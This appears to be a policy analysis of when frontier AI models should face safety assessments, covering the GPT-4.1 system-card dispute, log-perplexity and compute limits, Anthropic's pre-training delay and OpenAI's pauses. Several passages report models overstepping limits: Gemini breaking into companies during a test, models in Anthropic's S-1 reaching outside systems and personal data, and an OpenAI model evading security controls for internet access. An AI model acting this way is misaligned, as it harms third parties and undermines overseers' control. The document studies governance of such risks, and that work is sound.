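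The version of the act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. Such a clause addresses a weakness of compute thresholds, because a distilled model can inherit much of its teacher's ability with a small fraction of the compute.

### The dispute over GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model" and so would not get one. The next day, OpenAI published its revised Preparedness Framework and promised in the accompanying post, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), to publish its findings "with each frontier model release". Neither that promise nor the framework defines a frontier model, apart from giving o1 and o3 as examples.

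Whether GPT-4.1 was a significant advance depends on the model it is compared with. It solved 54.6% of the programming problems on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 33.2% for GPT-4o. But o3, which OpenAI released with a system card two days after GPT-4.1, solved about 69%. In May, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, the company's Johannes Heidecke defended releasing it without a system card, arguing that it introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and did not surpass o3 in intelligence. By then OpenAI had published some safety results for GPT-4.1 on a new web page.

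Heidecke's argument is reasonable for dangerous capabilities. If o3 was below a threshold on every relevant test and GPT-4.1 was weaker in all of those areas, GPT-4.1 was probably below it too. The argument is much weaker for refusals and alignment, because a less capable model can still behave worse. Owain Evans, who worked on *Emergent Misalignment*, reported within days that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers more often than GPT-4o after fine-tuning on insecure code. A system card normally covers behaviour as well as capability, so o3's card couldn't substitute for one on GPT-4.1.

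The other rules would have given different answers:

- Under Anthropic's policy at the time, the comparison would have been with the last fully assessed model. OpenAI had tested GPT-4.5 and its o3-based research agent in February, so neither the fourfold rule nor the six-month rule would clearly have required a full assessment.
- Google DeepMind's current framework would probably have required one if GPT-4.1 counted as a later version of GPT-4o, because its coding performance was materially better.
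- The EU's duties had not yet begun. If they had, GPT-4.1 would have been a new model or the same one depending on its base. Under the Code of Practice, the gain in coding would probably have required an updated assessment either way.
- SB 53 did not exist yet either, and GPT-4.1 might have been below its compute threshold. If it was above, a developer would have found it hard to argue that the model was neither new nor substantially modified.

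OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by stating its comparison in advance. A rule that exempts models weaker than the company's best from new dangerous-capability tests is defensible if the company also publishes behavioural tests for every release.

### Lineage, compute or measured capability?

A trigger based on lineage would require full testing of every new base model. The main argument for it is that developers have the least relevant experience when a base model is new. The developer always knows whether a run started from existing weights, so the rule would leave little room for dispute inside the company.

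A lineage rule alone can miss large changes to a model built on an old base. It would not have required new testing for R1, which DeepSeek made without a new pre-train. Yet it would require full testing of a small new model that was weaker than everything the company already sold. Outsiders would also have trouble checking compliance, as the long argument over GPT-5.2 shows.

Compute is easier to verify. A company plans its compute budget before a training run, so a regulator can know months ahead that a model will cross a threshold, and can check the company's reported figure against its chips and electricity use. But compute is a poor measure of what a model can do. Two base models of similar quality may differ severalfold in compute, as Microsoft's claims about MAI-2 suggest, and a better harness can make a model more capable without any training compute. A fixed threshold also becomes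 less meaningful as methods improve, because a model below it next year may be more capable than one above it today.

Measured capability is closest to what the rules are meant to control, and it reflects gains from any source, including a change of harness, which would not trigger a rule based on lineage or compute. However, a developer has to test a model to find out whether it needs further testing. Quick automated tests can do this, but they can miss an ability, so OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound. Small gains can also add up unnoticed if the developer compares each update only with the previous one.

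A calendar rule solves that last problem with little effort, but it can be too slow. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cybersecurity within a few months, and a change that fast could happen between two six-monthly reports.

It is probably best for any one of these triggers to start a full assessment of dangerous capabilities. A new base model or a large planned training run would trigger one before any scores were available. A measured gain since the last full assessment would cover cases like R1, and a time limit would cover gradual change. Some tests would be unnecessary, but they cost little compared with a frontier training run.

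Even that combination would not have triggered testing of the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, which probably involved no new base model, large training run or jump in dangerous capability. Tests of behaviour need a lower trigger, and the safest is any change to the weights of a model that people are about to use.

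## Should safety checks and limits apply before and during pre-training?

A rule that applies only when a model is about to be released does not cover an unfinished training run or a finished model that the developer keeps to itself. Serious harm could happen at either stage. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed checks that would apply before a new base model exists. OpenAI wants developers to agree on the checks among themselves, while Anthropic wants the law to require them.

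### Harm before release

People who use Claude send requests to a service that Anthropic controls, but someone with a copy of the weights could run the model on other machines, as Teknófilo's *Anthropic retrasa el entrenamiento de su próxima IA para mejorar su seguridad* points out. Anthropic could then neither monitor it nor switch it off. Post-training can be cheap, as it was for DeepSeek's R1, so a capable group could steal a base model before Anthropic finished it, do its own post-training and leave out the safety part. Anthropic discusses the risk of theft in its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. The filing names foreign states and Anthropic's own insiders as possible thieves, including people who might get a job there under a false identity, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

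Models can also do damage while developers are still testing them. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face is the best-known case, but KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several others. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. Google disclosed this in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Anthropic's S-1 describes four models that reached outside systems in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. In one session, an early version of a model found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organisation's system and reached an individual's personal data.

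These incidents are a good argument for safety checks before internal testing and use, but a weaker one for checks before pre-training, because the models had already gone through post-training and had access to tools. During pre-training, a network only predicts text and has no way to act.

The main reason for an earlier check is the risk of theft, since a developer has to secure the computing cluster before it holds valuable weights. The developer also has to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data before the model learns it, because safeguards added later are easier to undo. Money may also matter, since a company that has just paid for a large pre-training run will be reluctant to leave the result unused.

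### A limit on log-perplexity

In the post where OpenAI published its base models' log-perplexity, Jakub Pachocki proposed an industry standard that would set a first limit, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and state what developers must achieve before anyone crosses it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. He expects that as base models improve, today's methods of auditing alignment will work less well and models will recognise more often when they are being tested or trained. He also thinks AI will speed up alignment research, but probably not enough to keep up with the fastest possible progress in pre-training.

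Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be. Suppose it were 0.70, the upper end of the range in which he expects further transformative abilities. A developer would forecast a run's final log-perplexity before training. It could start the run if the forecast were 0.75, but at 0.69 it would need the better monitor or a smaller run. Because forecasts can be wrong, it would also have to measure log-perplexity during training and stop if it reached 0.70. If the forecast error had a standard deviation of 0.01 (an invented figure), a run forecast to end at 0.705 would have about a 31% chance of ending below 0.70.

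An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), relies on tests of dangerous abilities instead. When a model fails such a test, its developer pauses some of its work, and other developers pause related work once notified. They resume when they meet agreed safety conditions. Pachocki's limit would stop developers before a test had found anything and before they knew what the next ability was, which is an advantage if existing tests wouldn't detect it. But companies would also have to give up a stronger model without evidence of any particular danger. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, stresses how unpredictable such abilities have been. That unpredictability makes it hard to choose a number for the limit, but it is also part of why Pachocki wants a limit.

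On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI can surpass people, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, and the limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that they give governments no specific role and do not specify who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

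### Replies and objections

Microsoft supported OpenAI. Mustafa Suleyman published a value for MAI-2 and committed the company to reporting its pre-training progress on a common test set. Ajeya Cotra of METR called log-perplexity a natural measure to track and to build limits around. thezvi would at first accept values that outsiders can't compare between companies, because the most urgent need is to know how fast each company's own models are improving. Diario TI reported that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also welcomed the measure as a step towards a common one. Anthropic has said, however, that it prefers capability tests.

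Gains from post-training are the hardest problem for the proposal. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit a little below GPT-4's value, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5, the more capable of the two. Pachocki thinks post-training draws out abilities the base model already has, so in his view a limit on the base model also limits what post-training can achieve. But developers would have to set the limit to account for all future post-training, which they can't forecast. A second limit, on abilities measured after post-training, would handle this better, and Pachocki's "other measurements" leave room for one.

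The laboratories' log-perplexity values are also hard to compare, and a binding limit would make this worse by changing companies' incentives. A company that publishes its value to show progress wants a low number, but a company near a limit wants a high one. If the test text were the developer's own code, as OpenAI's is, the developer could leave some code out of pre-training, finish just above the limit, and add the code back during mid-training. The standard would therefore have to cover every later version of the weights and several kinds of text, and someone other than the developer would have to choose the text.

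### A limit on compute

A limit on training compute is easier to enforce because compute is easier to verify. One option in *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 proposal for an enforceable pause, is to cap the number of GPUs that one organisation may hold. Others include freezing each company at its current capability level, or letting the other companies catch up with the leader but not pass it.

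A compute limit becomes less strict as training methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient each year (an invented rate), a run at the limit two years later would achieve what took nine times as much compute when the limit was set. A limit on log-perplexity doesn't loosen in this way. One METR employee, writing in a personal capacity as Tenobrus, prefers log-perplexity to compute for this reason, but doubts that it is exactly the right measure for slowing AI development. If Microsoft's claim about MAI-2's efficiency is right, a compute limit set between the amounts Microsoft and OpenAI used would have blocked the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol but allowed Microsoft's equally good one.

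Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments had built their rules on the assumption that larger pre-training runs would lead to more advanced AI, and that reasoning at the time of use was undermining this assumption. The objection applies to limits on a base model's log-perplexity and to limits on its training compute, since longer reasoning changes neither. A compute limit can at least count the compute used for reinforcement learning, as California's law does.

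AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers build AI systems above a specified level of capability. Compute and log-perplexity are only proxies for capability. They would probably work best together. Planned compute would determine which runs inspectors examine, and log-perplexity, measured on agreed text, would help decide whether a run may continue.

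### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Its chief executive announced this on 30 November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, he said that no incident had prompted the delay and that its main purpose was to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

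Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that, in the meantime, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. The company now requires its most sensitive models to run on clusters that few people can access, and it is revising its pre-training data and reinforcement learning environments. Teknófilo adds that Anthropic wants to judge whether it can supervise a technical advance properly before using it in training.

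Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the rate OpenAI's base models improved in 2026, six weeks corresponds to an improvement of about 0.018 in log-perplexity. The actual setback may be smaller, because smaller research projects are continuing and Amodei expects them to make up some of the delay (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The run may therefore use a better method when it starts.

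### The 14-day wait

After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. Researchers may use it for safety and security work during that time, once Anthropic considers it safe for internal use. Amodei regards this as an experiment and a first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

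How much a wait slows development depends on how much better the new model is at research. Suppose the new model would make research r times as fast as the old one. During a wait of W days, researchers still work at the old speed. Making up the lost work then takes W × (1 − 1/r) days at the new speed, which is the net delay:

| Wait | New model 1.25 times as fast | 2 times as fast | 10 times as fast |
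|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.8 days | 7 days | 12.6 days |
| 60 days | 12 days | 30 days | 54 days |
| 90 days | 18 days | 45 days | 81 days |

A 14-day wait delays progress little when each model is only slightly better than the last, and most when a new model greatly speeds up research, which is when people most need time to study it. But each wait can delay progress by at most 14 days. If a model made research ten times as fast, that would give people very little time to understand it before the next one arrived.

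### Amodei's proposals for a law

Three of Amodei's five principles could directly affect pre-training. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that frontier companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start training a new frontier model, and again when they start using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine models, and regulators could block training as well as releases. Regulators could also stop training if a model passes capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers these thresholds to compute limits but doesn't say what they should be.

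A regulator can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so a decision to block pre-training would have to rely on a forecast, the developer's security and test results from earlier models. In his review of the essay, thezvi also worries that a company could easily game a compulsory risk report. That problem would be worst at the start of a run, when outsiders have no results to compare with the company's predictions.

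David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. He says the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article. Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier, so they probably would not cover most of those models. The objection still applies to a company trying to catch up, which would have to pay for the same tests and delays with much less revenue.

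Anthropic had circulated a much weaker draft bill on Capitol Hill in October, according to Tech Trenches, a technology blog. Under that draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and it would have to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The department could hardly show that about a model that had not begun training, so the draft would have given the government little power over pre-training.

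### Can anyone verify the delay?

Anthropic had already disclosed in its S-1, filed on 26 October, that it had recently put off pre-training a new frontier base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft. This is probably the same delay that Amodei announced five weeks later, with alignment added as a reason. The filing listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that pauses could reduce revenue and leave the company behind its competitors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own except by admitting outside evaluators. The six-week delay is a modest exception to that conclusion, if it happened as described.

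Tech Trenches argues that outsiders can't check whether Anthropic delayed the run. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the run begin. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment are good enough to end the delay. The blog accepts that the schedule probably changed, because a false statement in an S-1 carries legal risk, but that doesn't establish how long the delay was or what it cost.

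The 14-day wait has the same weakness. Anthropic decides what counts as safety work, and Tech Trenches notes that Amodei doesn't say whether anyone will check which jobs used the new model. An outside evaluator could verify both promises fairly easily with access to the records that clusters keep of the jobs they run. These would show when pre-training began and which teams used a new model in its first 14 days. METR staff spent more than two months inside Anthropic in 2026, so such access is possible in principle. An evaluator would also need to see the original schedule for the next run before the company changed it.

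### OpenAI's pauses

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, Axios reported. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused work on its most capable models again, after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorised internet access, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. In a statement quoted by the Press Trust of India, OpenAI said the pause covered training, evaluation and inference "with tool-use (defined broadly)". If "with tool-use" applies to all three activities, ordinary pre-training could have continued.

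The difference follows from what had gone wrong. OpenAI's agents had caused harm while acting in training or test environments, so stopping those activities removed the immediate danger. Anthropic delayed a run that could not cause such harm itself but would have produced weights it did not yet think it could protect. But Anthropic had also suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments after its own incidents.

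OpenAI's September proposal has the same focus. It would require a safety case before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. For a reinforcement learning run, the developer can test the model it is about to train, try to break out of the training environment, and check whether its monitors notice. A safety case for pre-training would have much less evidence. It could cover the security of the cluster and the content of the corpus, but the rest would depend on predictions about the future model.

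OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it doesn't know whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Its strongest argument for shared rules is that a company that slows down alone may let a less careful competitor take the lead. The argument applies equally to Anthropic's delay.

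### Testing a model before pre-training is finished

Developers can forecast a run's final loss from much smaller runs that use the same method. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It had also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems. Other abilities were harder to forecast. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was sensible given what was known beforehand, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend and did very well.

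During the run, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and can test each one. A late checkpoint usually has a loss close to the final model's. For example, the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that training Chinchilla on only half its tokens would have given a loss of 1.996 instead of 1.974. But a small fall in loss can still come with an important new ability. Towards the end of training, developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, and the loss then falls faster. A test of a checkpoint saved before then can therefore underestimate the final model's abilities unless the developer first trains a copy briefly with a falling learning rate.

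Base models are also bad at following instructions, so it is more informative to test a copy of the checkpoint after some trial post-training. This is feasible, since Bansal and colleagues have applied reinforcement learning to partly pre-trained models with good results. Post-training four checkpoints on the scale of R1 would add about 22% to the cost of V3's run. Four trials at 1% of that cost each would add only 4%, but would be more likely to miss abilities.

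Trial post-training is probably better at ranking checkpoints than at ruling out an ability. A checkpoint that fails a dangerous task after a short trial may still learn it with more reinforcement learning, as one of Qu's small models did with a harmless task.

Early tests of behaviour can also be misleading because post-training can reverse which of two models behaves better, as it did in Tice and colleagues' experiment. A developer who stopped a run because of the base model's score could discard the model that would have behaved better after post-training.

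Knowledge is easier to check early. If a developer has filtered out text about biological weapons, accuracy on a suitable multiple-choice test should stay near chance throughout the run. If accuracy starts to rise a quarter of the way through, the filter has probably missed something, and the developer can fix the corpus and start again, losing only that quarter of the run.
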